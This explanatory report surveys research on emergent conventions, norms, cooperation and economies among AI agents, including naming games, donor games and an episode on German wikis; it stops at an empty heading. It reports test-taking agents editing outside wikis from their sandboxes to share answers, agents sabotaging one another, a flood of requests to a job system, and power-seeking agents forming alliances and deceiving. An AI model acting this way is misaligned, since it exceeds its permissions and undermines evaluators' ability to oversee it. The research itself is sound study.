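# Emergent subcultures and economies among AI agents, and whether their values could diverge from human interests

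## What it means for AI agents to have norms, a subculture or an economy

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, and a growing number of them read and write in places that other agents also use. Groups of these agents sometimes settle on shared names, rules or prices that no person gave them. In May and June 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was putting through timed tests discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their sandboxes (the closed-off computer environments where the tests ran). They used the wikis to leave questions and answers for agents at an earlier stage of the same test. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, and nobody had asked them to cooperate. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found that the agents chose their pages,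 usernames and wording largely by copying what earlier agents had left visible.

Can groups of AI agents develop their own norms, creeds or trading arrangements, and could these conflict with what people want? Answering this requires fairly strict definitions, because words such as "culture" and "value" come from the study of people and carry assumptions that may not hold for software.

### How one agent's output changes another's behaviour

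In this report, an AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and some memory, so that it can act over many steps. Usage varies, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of such systems, draws on several competing definitions rather than a single one.

The AI Village, a long-running project of the research initiative AI Digest, runs its agents in a loop. Kozobarich followed its 27 agents as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. At the start of a session, the software gives each model a prompt containing its name, its goal, its tools, recent group chat messages and its memory file. The model reasons about what to do and takes one action, such as a click or a chat message, and the loop repeats. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it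 and continues from the summary. All of this has to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once.

One agent can influence another just by writing a line in the chat that ends up in the other's prompt, because the second agent then acts on different text. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) names only three things that distinguish one agent from another: the underlying model, the scaffolding (the software around the model) and the context. Two agents with the same model and scaffolding can therefore differ only in context, and other agents can write part of that context.

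A shared store of messages lets the influence outlast the writer. On the German wikis a username was typically active for two hours, while the pages stayed readable until the moderator deleted them, about a fortnight later in the typical case. De Marzo and colleagues measured how strongly the visible text shaped what came next. Take two competing forms, A and B, for the same thing, and let ρ be the share of A among the instances already on the page. The chance that an agent writes A is then roughly

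$$P(A \mid \rho) = \mu_A + (1 - \mu_A - \mu_B)\,\rho$$

where μ_A is the chance of writing A when the page shows only B, and μ_B is the reverse. If these two "floors" are 0.05 and 0.04, an agent on a page where three quarters of the instances are A writes A about 73% of the time. The floors capture the model's own habits. For terms that the agents had coined on the wiki the two floors added up to 0.09 on average, and for typographic habits such as capital letters to 0.28, so the coined terms depended almost wholly on what other agents had written. The server logs do not record what each agent read, so the formula relates writing to what was on view and not to what the agent attended to.

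A population is a set of AI agents that can affect one another, whether they are copies of one model or of several. A pattern in a population is emergent if interaction among the agents produced it and it was neither in their instructions nor already present in each agent alone.

### Conventions, norms, moral codes, subcultures and economies

A convention is a shared way of doing something that each member of a group follows because the others do. Driving on the left is a convention, because driving on the right would work equally well if everyone did it. The wiki agents used both "R4" and "#4" to label the fourth round of a test. Neither label was better, and agents mostly wrote whichever they found on the page.

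A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should act, usually backed by approval or punishment. People who queue at a bus stop expect others to queue and also think that they should, so somebody who pushes in gets angry looks. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, looked for both expectations, about what others will do and what they should do, in groups of four agents playing a public goods game. Every round, each agent received 10 points and put some of them into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each point in the pot thus earned the group 1.6 points but returned only 0.4 to the giver. After each round, the agents privately reported what contribution they considered typical and what they considered acceptable.

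The contributions that agents reported as acceptable and as typical both helped to predict what they did next. An agent whose contribution differed from the figure it had called acceptable tended to move towards that figure, by about a fifth of the gap. The "typical" figure had a slightly weaker effect. This is better evidence of a norm than high contributions would be, since agents may also contribute because they imitate others or because generosity benefits them. The evidence is still imperfect, because asking the agents raised contributions in all four of the small, older models that Muralidharan and colleagues used, so the measurement partly produced the behaviour it measured. In one of those models, GPT-4o-mini, the "acceptable" figure also had no clear effect on the next move.

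A group has a moral code when it treats a set of norms as a matter of right and wrong, not only as useful. Doctors' rules on confidentiality are part of one. Agents in the AI Village came close to having a moral code when they raised money for Doctors Without Borders and adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should rely on official links and public receipts rather than on an agent's good character. Moral language alone is much weaker evidence. In an Anthropic experiment in which agents had sabotaged one another's work, one of them wrote: "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." The agent applied moral words to its own conduct, which it could have learned to do from human writing. For such apologies to be part of a moral code, the other agents would have to expect them and respond when none came.

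A subculture consists of norms, beliefs and symbols that a group holds and passes on to newcomers. Skateboarders, for example, have slang, admired figures and a notion of selling out, which beginners pick up along with the tricks. The Village agents have something that resembles a founding story. They once hallucinated a document, spent a day searching for it and, when people told them it did not exist, interpreted the correction as gaslighting. In a history of the Village, one agent later described the episode as a formative moment in which the agents trusted their collective experience over official statements. The story contains a belief and a symbol, but it is doubtful that the agents pass them on to newcomers, because Kozobarich also reports that they write histories that no one reads.

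An agent economy is production, exchange and payment in which AI agents make the decisions, much as stallholders in a street market decide what to stock and what to charge. Anthropic built a small part of such an agent economy when it had three to eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale costs, each instructed to maximise its own profit. A fuller economy would also have agents that make things, buy them and hold the money.

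### Reading "values" as patterns of choice

An agent or group can have values in the sense that it consistently favors some things over others when it cannot have everything, whether or not it feels or cares about anything. A railway company, for example, may put punctuality before comfort for decades, even as its entire staff changes, and nobody supposes that the company has feelings about it.

Another Anthropic experiment shows how one can measure such a pattern. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the other two. Each copy could keep following its order or reach an agreement with its rivals. In 120 runs per model, 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. One can count these differences in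 what the models choose under pressure without taking a position on machine consciousness.

Agents' choices are also a better guide than their statements. Anthropic concluded that its models understand in the abstract that a source may have its own incentives, but aren't disposed to act on that knowledge unprompted. After an online gathering of agents in September 2026, an agent called Rhea described the event as "the best 30 minutes of my job so far", according to The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about*, a reprinted New York Times report. The remark is evidence of what the model writes when its owner asks whether it had a good time. The same report cites critics who object even to the word "agent" because they think it attributes too much to statistical tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* partly answers this objection by using "autonomy" only for technical automation without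 a human in the loop. Muralidharan and colleagues likewise use their agents' reports without treating them as human-like mental states.

### Four questions for every case

1. Did the pattern arise from interaction?
2. Does it persist when members change?
3. Does it conflict with what people want?
4. Does it have effects outside the group?

It is hard to show that agents have influenced one another, because copies of one model resemble one another from the start. When Anthropic started a group of agents at the same moment to build a game, 18 out of 30 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop, several agents across several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Someone who saw only the results might mistake either pattern for a convention the agents had developed together.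 Researchers can check by running the same agents separately, where they cannot read one another's output, and seeing whether the pattern still appears. They also have to rule out human steering, in which people direct, prompt or imitate agents whose behaviour looks spontaneous.

Persistence matters because a habit that disappears with the first agents to adopt it can do only limited harm. The wiki conventions survived an almost complete turnover of writers. *Reading the Room* (2026) examines how newcomers learn norms. An agent had to work out a group's hidden norm before it could see the other members' answers and reasoning. The norms were arbitrary, so the study is evidence about how norms pass to new members, not how they begin. The paper also compares the agents with children, who copy a pointless action less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The agents kept copying despite explicit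 penalties, which is more troubling because it suggests that a useless or harmful norm could last a long time among them.

Whether a pattern conflicts with what people want depends on which people are considered. The wiki agents helped one another to pass, which a test-taker's instructions would seem to favour. But an examiner learns little from a test whose candidates share answers, and the wikis' moderator, who had no part in the test, eventually deleted almost everything the agents had written. The agents therefore also affected someone outside their group, whereas the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game did not, since no real customer paid their prices.

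An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a hospital runs ten ordering agents that leave notes in a shared log. One marks an urgent order "blue", the others read the log and copy it, and ten new agents working alone never produce the word. The hospital then replaces all ten, and the replacements pick up "blue" from the log. The pattern arose from interaction and persists, but the staff can read it and do not mind, and no supplier sees it. Now suppose blue orders skip the budget check, and the agents begin to mark routine orders blue because these arrive sooner. The habit now conflicts with what the hospital wants, and if other hospitals run short of gloves as a result, it also has effects outside the group. If the hospital had wiped the log before replacing the agents, the practice might have ended with them, however much damage it had already done.

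### Divergence, and two things that resemble it

Divergence means that a group's norms or arrangements come to conflict with what the affected people want. It may start with an accident that other agents copy, or with selection, in which some agents or practices spread because of their traits.

A single misaligned model is a different problem, because it pursues something its developers did not intend whether or not other agents are present. The company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns of ten agents each, four with agents from a single developer's model and one with a mixture. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) reports that the Claude agents stayed honest among themselves but behaved differently in the mixed town. If that holds up, testing the Claude model in isolation would have missed the change, though one mixed town is thin evidence. A developer can retrain or withdraw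 a faulty model, but a faulty norm may be stored in a shared log that no developer controls. De Marzo and colleagues point out that anyone able to write on the wiki pages could have steered later agents without access to the models or their prompts.

Bad collective results can also arise without a norm. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, and in one run they sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. The agents had each arrived at the same impatient tactic without needing a shared expectation.

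Observers may also mistake harmless difference for divergence. An outsider may need a minute to decode a private shorthand such as "R4", but it harms nobody. Even so, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 472* that means of communication which emerge among agents can make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own. He was referring to both the wikis and the message board that OpenAI's agents built in July 2026, and he offers this as a worry, not a measured result. The wiki data give it some support, because the newly coined forms spread most purely by copying, and a false claim about the right answer is the same sort of new content. Shorthand seems harmless as long as people can read it and nothing they care about depends on it.

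### How much agents deal with one another in late 2026

Most agents still deal mainly with people and websites. An October 2026 report in The Indian Express describes agents as working primarily with humans one-on-one while beginning to collaborate. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 85% of the agent requests the security company HUMAN measured that month went to product and search pages. Anthropic wrote in August that "true multiagent systems are still in their infancy".

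Companies' use of AI agents is growing but still at an early stage. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior leaders in the United States between April and June 2026 and found that 15% of businesses were orchestrating several agents at scale, 43% were expanding their use of agents, and 42% were still testing them or had only a few in place (News Anyway, *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026). These shares add up to 100%, which leaves out firms without agents, so the 15% figure would presumably be lower for all businesses. McKinsey's yearly survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of large organisations were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of smaller organisations stayed at 22%. However, these organisations' agents may not interact with each other.

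When agents do work together, one is often in charge. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes products in which a model hands parts of a job to copies of itself. Anthropic finds that agents do this well because they can treat another agent as a tool with a defined input and output, but that they have trouble when they interact as long-lived equals with their own goals.

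The largest open network where AI agents interact as equals is Moltbook, a social network built for them. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) analyses about 2.4 million posts and 3.2 million comments by 174,458 Moltbook agents from January to March 2026. Much of this traffic involves little back-and-forth. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that only 3.3% of the links between Moltbook agents ran in both directions, against 22% on Twitter. In *Superminds Test* (2026), researchers posted 50 threads in an agent society. A reply had only to give the next number in a sequence, but 35 of the threads got no reply. Agents in small groups can also fail to address each other. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records that when agents from several developers shared a channel during a Pokémon game, 72% of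 their 7,711 posts named no other agent.

But counts of replies and names probably understate how much agents influence one another. Agents on the German wikis picked up one another's vocabulary by reading pages whose authors had already stopped running, so no reply was possible.

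## Shared conventions: the naming game

The logs of the German wikis do not show what each agent read, but researchers can watch a convention form step by step in a laboratory exercise called the naming game, which goes back to work by Luc Steels in 1995. Players meet in pairs, and each tries to give the same name as its partner. Nobody sees the whole group or chooses a name on its behalf, yet groups of people have settled on one shared name in experiments. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replaced the people with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025.

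### Rules and results

The standard group consisted of 24 agents, all running the same model. The software repeatedly drew two of them at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included only its last five meetings, with both letters and the points scored. The software shuffled the list each time so that no letter could benefit from its position.

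The researchers told the agents to maximise their own points in a two-player game. They did not mention a larger group and gave no extra points for agreement across it, but groups of all four models still agreed on a letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups did so by population round 15, while the older Llama 2 took longer. In the team's later papers, a population round contains as many meetings as there are agents. By that definition, 15 rounds in a group of 24 are 360 meetings, or about 30 for each agent. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds.

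### Six meetings among four agents

For a simpler version with only two names, Q and M, the researchers recorded how often Llama 3.1 chose each name after the most likely histories. These figures are enough to follow a small group by hand. The order of meetings below is invented, but each percentage is the recorded chance that an agent with that history makes that choice.

| Meeting | Agents | First agent's choice | Second agent's choice | Result |
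|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Q (49%, no history) | M (51%, no history) | mismatch |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | M (51%, no history) | M (51%, no history) | match |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | M (95%) | M (99%) | match |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | Q (99.5%) | M (99%) | mismatch |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | M (85%) | M (99.9%) | match |
| 6 | 1 and 4 | M (100%) | Q (84%) | mismatch |

After a match, an agent almost always repeats the name. After a mismatch it usually takes its partner's name, so agents 1 and 2 swap names after their first meeting. If agents remembered only their latest meeting, every mismatch would end in a swap, and the number of agents using each name would never change. With a longer memory, an agent can keep its name after a mismatch, so these numbers can change. By the end of meeting 6, agent 1 has seen M twice and Q once, so seeing Q once need not make it switch. Agent 4 has also seen M in two of its three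 meetings.

The published figures stop at the third choice. If each agent then uses the name it has seen most often from its partners, all four choose M and match in every later meeting. Game theorists call this rule fictitious play. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found that this rule described the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents better than a rule of repeating whatever had earned the most points.

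Their experiment also shows that agents can agree with their neighbours without the whole group settling on one name. Each of 16 agents had three fixed neighbours and ten letters to choose from. After about 200 meetings, most runs were down to three or fewer letters, but only a minority had reached a single one. On networks with tight clusters, agents ended up matching their partners about nine times in ten, but several letters survived because different clusters had settled on different ones. Agents with longer memories preserved more of these local conventions.

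### A preference that appears only in the group

Flint Ashery and colleagues found that groups of agents can favour one of two equally good names even when single agents have no favourite, which they call a collective bias. Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory chose M over Q 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is close enough to half to be chance. Without a collective bias, about half of the groups should have ended on each name, but all 40 groups of these agents ended on M. So did all 40 groups of Llama 3 agents and 36 of 40 groups of Llama 2 agents. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 26 of 40 groups ended on M. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

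The bias comes from how the agents respond to their histories. Llama 3.1 agents that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 85% of the time, but the model chose it only 45% of the time. By the third choice, agents overall chose M 56% of the time. More agents then had successful matches with M, which led them to choose it again. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, also developed a bias, so instruction tuning cannot be the only cause.

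It is therefore only partly true that the members lack the group's bias. They lack it on their first choice, but each agent already has the uneven response to mirrored histories. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used this to predict group behaviour from a single model. They presented the model with every possible memory and recorded the probability of each word. If s_m is the share of agents with memory m, and T_m(a, b) is the chance that an agent with memory a ends up with memory m after meeting an agent with memory b, then in a very large group

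$$\frac{ds_m}{dt} = \sum_{a,b} T_m(a,b)\,s_a s_b - s_m$$

The sum counts agents arriving at memory m, and the last term counts agents leaving it. All the probabilities come from testing one model by itself, but a developer who tests only the model's first choices would miss the result.

Flint and colleagues replaced the letters with word pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes. For "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay". For "her" and "his", the single agents hardly differed, but groups of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". In a small group, a word that gains an early lead by chance can spread through the group before the model's leaning takes effect, but chance matters less as groups get larger. The share of GPT-4o groups that chose "African" over "White" rose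 from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew.

### How few agents can overturn a settled name

A settled convention tends to last because every meeting reinforces it. To test how firmly it holds, Flint Ashery and colleagues introduced a committed minority of agents that always used the other name. All other agents started with a memory full of successful meetings on the settled name.

A simple calculation shows why the size of the minority matters. Suppose each ordinary agent uses the name it saw most often in its last five meetings. If a quarter of the group is committed to a new name, about 10% of the ordinary agents will soon have met committed partners in at least three of their last five meetings, and they switch. This raises the new name's share from 25% to about 33%. At that level, about 20% of ordinary agents see it most often, and the change speeds up until everyone has switched.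 If only a tenth of the group is committed, fewer than 1% of ordinary agents switch at first, and the new name stalls at about 11%.

The models differed widely in the number of committed agents they needed:

| Model | Group size | To replace M, the favoured name | To replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
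| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. These figures are coarse because one agent in 24 is about four percentage points, and the researchers tested only one pair of letters. They also ran the Llama 3 test only three times, with a memory of three meetings instead of five. For comparison, the threshold was 25% in experiments with people, and estimates from theoretical models range from 10% to 40%.

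Later work casts doubt on whether a group has a single threshold. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the threshold for every pair among eight names for emotions. In groups of agents running a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could move the group from one name to another, while the reverse move took more than 63%. A minority too small to replace name A with name B directly could sometimes move the group from A to C and then from C to B. Such shortcuts were rare, and fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate name reduced the total number of committed agents needed across both steps.

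The position of the committed agents matters too. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents on a network where a few had many more contacts than the rest. The median minority needed to change the group's convention was 3% if its members held the best-connected positions, 16% if they sat at random positions and 35% if they had the fewest contacts. Someone could therefore redirect such a group without hacking any agent or altering any message. The game makes redirection easy in one respect, because both names bring the same reward once everyone uses them. Agents might be slower to give up a convention that brought them a higher reward than its rival.

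### Are the models remembering a known game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. They first object to the simulation's code, where they found a rule from the classic naming game that makes two players who match drop all their other names. This rule makes later matches on the same name more likely.

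In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the rule is a standard part of the game and acts only within pairs, so it does not explain how pairs that settled on different names come to agree. The recorded choices support this. A Llama 3.1 agent that had matched on M and then met a partner using Q switched to Q 84% of the time, so an earlier match did not force it to keep using M. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents could choose from all ten letters at every meeting, and most of the letters still fell out of use.

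Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is that language models were probably trained on research about coordination games, so a model that recognises one may reproduce the outcome it learned in training. An observer could not tell such agents from agents that were working out a convention for themselves. To test whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed its rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what theory the rules resembled, what a player should do after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that play would converge on one choice, though less reliably.

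In response, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered one opponent. This weakens the objection, because "repeat what worked" is good advice only with a fixed partner. In a group of 24, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. The researchers also cite the committed minorities and the Llama 3.1 groups that dropped a shared name unprompted. In both cases, a player following the remembered advice would have kept the winning name.

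Both sides rely partly on asking models about the game, which shows what a model can recall on request but not what drives its choices during play. The minority experiments are better evidence because they change what agents encounter and measure how their behaviour changes. They rule out a memorised script that always leads to one letter, but not the possibility that the models learned from human writing to match a partner. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that it is difficult to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides such prior knowledge.

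A learned habit of matching explains only part of the outcome. Passaro and colleagues gave their simulated agents fixed choice probabilities, recorded earlier from real models, and changed only who met whom. With GPT-4o's probabilities, 10,000 agents settled on "she" over "he" in every run when any two could meet, but on "he" in 95% of runs when each had four fixed neighbours. Agents with Llama's probabilities, choosing between "young" and "old", never agreed when any two could meet but always did with four fixed neighbours. Agreement disappeared again when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting. Training supplied the probabilities in all of these runs, but the pattern of contact determined whether agents settled on "she" or "he", and whether they agreed at all on "young" or "old".

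### Agreement without contact

Copies of one model can also agree with little or no contact, as when 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same branch name. At least 35% of the possible pairs of agents therefore matched, although each agent could have typed any name. By comparison, two unbiased players of the naming game match on their first attempt 10% of the time when they have only ten letters to choose from.

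Anthropic found the same uniformity in larger decisions. When it asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either ray tracers (programs that draw scenes by following rays of light) or compilers that can compile their own code. The agents could communicate, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do badly if both defect, all agents adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. The same disposition in every copy could also partly explain the matching prices among Anthropic's selling agents, or the quick suspicion among its agents with conflicting tasks.

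This makes emergence hard to prove from the final result alone. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let Llama 3 agents choose from the whole alphabet, the groups settled on A, but single agents already overwhelmingly preferred A before interacting. Testing first choices reveals this kind of preference, but not a shared leaning that appears only after certain histories, as with Q and M. To detect that, researchers also need to rerun the same agents with different partners, which they can do in a laboratory but rarely on a public network.

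A mixture of models would also help, because agents from different developers should have fewer habits in common. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than its own did, since they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude. However, none of these naming-game studies mixed models within a group, and the models they used are well behind today's best. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) includes the somewhat newer GPT-5 mini, but it studies opinions instead of names. In its groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size.

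Mehdizadeh and Hilbert came closest to testing a mixed group when they took 240 decisions by Gemini 2.0 Flash and gave the same histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice in 95% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94%. Models from different companies may therefore be less independent than they appear, at least when the options are meaningless letters. When the options were "her" and "his", groups of one model settled on one word and groups of another model settled on the other, and nobody yet knows which word a mixed group would choose.

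## Cooperation, punishment and moral judgement in groups of agents

Cooperation is harder when each agent would do better by letting others contribute than in the naming game, where agents lose nothing by agreeing. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether groups of agents could sustain this harder kind of cooperation over ten generations. The three models they used are now old, but several later experiments build on their design or respond to it.

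### One round of the donor game

Twelve agents running the same model each began with 10 units and were told to end with as many as possible. In each round, the software paired them as donor and recipient. The donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. Agents alternated between the roles, and the researchers arranged the pairings to keep former partners apart, so a recipient could not give anything back to its donor.

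Suppose agent A gives half of its 10 units to B in the first round. A now has 5 units and B has 20. Together they have gained 5 units, but A is worse off. In the second round, A is paired with C, which received a similar gift in the first round and also has 20 units. C's prompt shows that A gave away 50%. If C gives half as well, A ends the round with 25 units. If A had given nothing and C had refused to reward it, A would still have 10. Generosity benefits an agent only when later donors check how it has treated others, a mechanism called indirect reciprocity.

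In later rounds, the donor also saw what the recipient's last partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. This history can help the donor tell whether an agent gave little because it was stingy or because it was withholding from a stingy partner. If donors punish both kinds of agent, agents have no reason to withhold from free-riders.

Small differences in generosity compound quickly. If every donor always gave half, agents would finish the 12 rounds with about 394 units on average. If donors gave three quarters, the average would be about 3,500, and if they gave everything, it would be 30,720.

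### How the three populations changed

After 12 rounds, the software kept the six richest agents and replaced the rest. The newcomers' prompts contained the survivors' strategies and scores, with instructions to modify these strategies into their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran the ten generations five times for each model. The totals below are rough figures given by the host of The Cognitive Revolution in *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a podcast interview with both researchers. The changes in giving come from each model's best run, and the punishment rates from a second version of the game.

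| Model | Average total reached | Change in share given, per generation | Encounters with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,000–5,000 | +4.35% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | a few hundred | +1.23% | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | almost no growth | −1.65% | 1.65% |

Claude's totals are what a population would earn if every donor gave about three quarters of its units, but cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents in those two runs gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population has to start above some threshold of generosity for cooperation to develop, though five runs are too few to establish one.

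The agents' strategies also changed over the generations. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with a gift of 40%. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62%, based later gifts mainly on the recipient's own last gift, and used a less generous formula for anyone who had given less than 24%. The corresponding GPT-4o agents opened with 20% in the first generation and 6% in the tenth. When the researchers showed donors only the recipient's own last gift, cooperation increased by a smaller amount among Claude agents and disappeared among Gemini agents.

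The cause of these changes is less clear. Successful strategies survived, but newcomers also rewrote them. A model that leans towards generosity would make the strategies more generous with each rewriting, even if survival were random. Claude newcomers often gave more than the survivors, and GPT-4o newcomers often gave less. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule out this explanation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the same problem by including runs without selection. Without such a comparison, the donor game shows that populations of different models changed in different directions, but not how much of the change came from the agents' interactions.

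### Paying to punish

In the second version, donors could also spend units to take away twice as many from the recipient. Gemini agents did this in about one encounter in seven, and their populations became much poorer. The wealth of GPT-4o populations changed little. Claude populations became somewhat richer, although their agents punished only a handful of times across all five runs, a rate of 0.06%. So few punishments can hardly explain the gain. The threat of punishment might, since the prompt included a warning that other agents could punish them, but the runs varied so much that chance is also plausible.

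Punishment creates a second temptation to free-ride, because the punisher takes a loss and everyone else benefits. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents playing a public goods game chose each round between a group whose members could sanction one another and a group without sanctions. The paper reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became free-riders. Better reasoning may therefore make agents less willing to cooperate, even when they can sanction one another.

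### Newer models and larger groups

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. In populations of 12 agents, strategies that earned more were more likely to replace others, until all 12 agents shared one attitude. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperation was the most frequent outcome in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

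GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model, with up to 70% of its runs ending in full cooperation, whereas OpenAI's older GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. The games differ, so the newer model may not be the only reason for the change. Cooperation was also easily disrupted. When Zúñiga Bolívar reversed 10% of moves at random to simulate occasional mistakes, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs that ended in all-round aggression rose from 2% to 24% under the standard prompt.

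In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write selfish and collective strategies for three games. They then simulated 512 users who could see how well another user was doing and copy that user's model and attitude (selfish or collective). In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone earned little.

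The payoffs in their public goods game help to explain this result. An agent that contributes one point gets back 2/n points in a group of n, which is half a point in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The agents were also anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Donors in Vallinder and Hughes's game could withhold gifts from a particular free-rider, but agents in this game could punish a free-rider only by hurting the whole group. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies an alternative in which agents build reputations through public gossip when there is no official record.

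Newer models are not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against fixed strategies in 38 games. It found that models from different companies and generations differed in how much they cooperated, though each of the nine played each combination of game and opponent only once.

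### A community whose values the researchers set

Willis and colleagues told agents to be selfish or collective. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, used a finer set of values and gave the agents more to do. Their community had 25 GPT-4o agents and three factories. Each simulated day, agents could work, explore, give gifts, attack one another, add new members and send messages. Each agent needed about one unit of resources a day, and the software removed any agent that ran out.

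A factory with n workers ran at an efficiency of

$$\eta(n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3(n-6)}}$$

and its workers divided the output equally. At full efficiency, the three factories together produced 25 units a day. With eight or nine workers in each, they would produce about 17, while 25 agents needed about 25. The agents began with savings of 7 to 9 units each, so a gift or an attack could decide which of them lasted.

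Zhang and colleagues took ten basic values, such as benevolence, power and tradition, from Shalom Schwartz's widely used psychological theory. They used prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time and measured how the population changed. Removing either benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly. Emphasising power or stimulation kept it low, while conformity made almost no difference. The population also changed abruptly once about a quarter of agents lacked benevolence, or once about three quarters placed more emphasis on power.

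The researchers also estimated how many agents a stable community could lose before it headed for collapse. The unaltered community could lose about 19. Removing benevolence from the agents' values lowered that number to about 5, and removing power, a value that sounds dangerous, lowered it to about 11.

Power also had mixed effects on behaviour. Emphasising it correlated with more betrayal and deception (0.87 for each, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but also with more cooperation (0.67). Tradition correlated even more strongly with cooperation (0.93), and benevolence correlated with sycophancy (0.79), or telling others what they want to hear.

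Agents that want power may cooperate more because they need allies. A message from the experiment reads: "Join forces with me for a guaranteed attack." In such an alliance, two agents cooperate at the expense of a third. Betrayal rose more than cooperation as power became more widespread, so the community's score for cooperation minus betrayal fell from 0.9 to 0.7. A developer who rewarded agents simply for cooperating could encourage such alliances.

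The result is useful mainly as a warning against guessing a group's behaviour from the name of a value. Prompts shift behaviour less reliably than training does, and GPT-5 labelled the behaviours, so the correlations depend partly on what it classifies as cooperation. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately made resources scarce, which makes benevolence matter more than it might in a richer community. A check with a Mistral model gave similar patterns, though the exact tipping points depend on the model.

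### Moral judgements after a discussion

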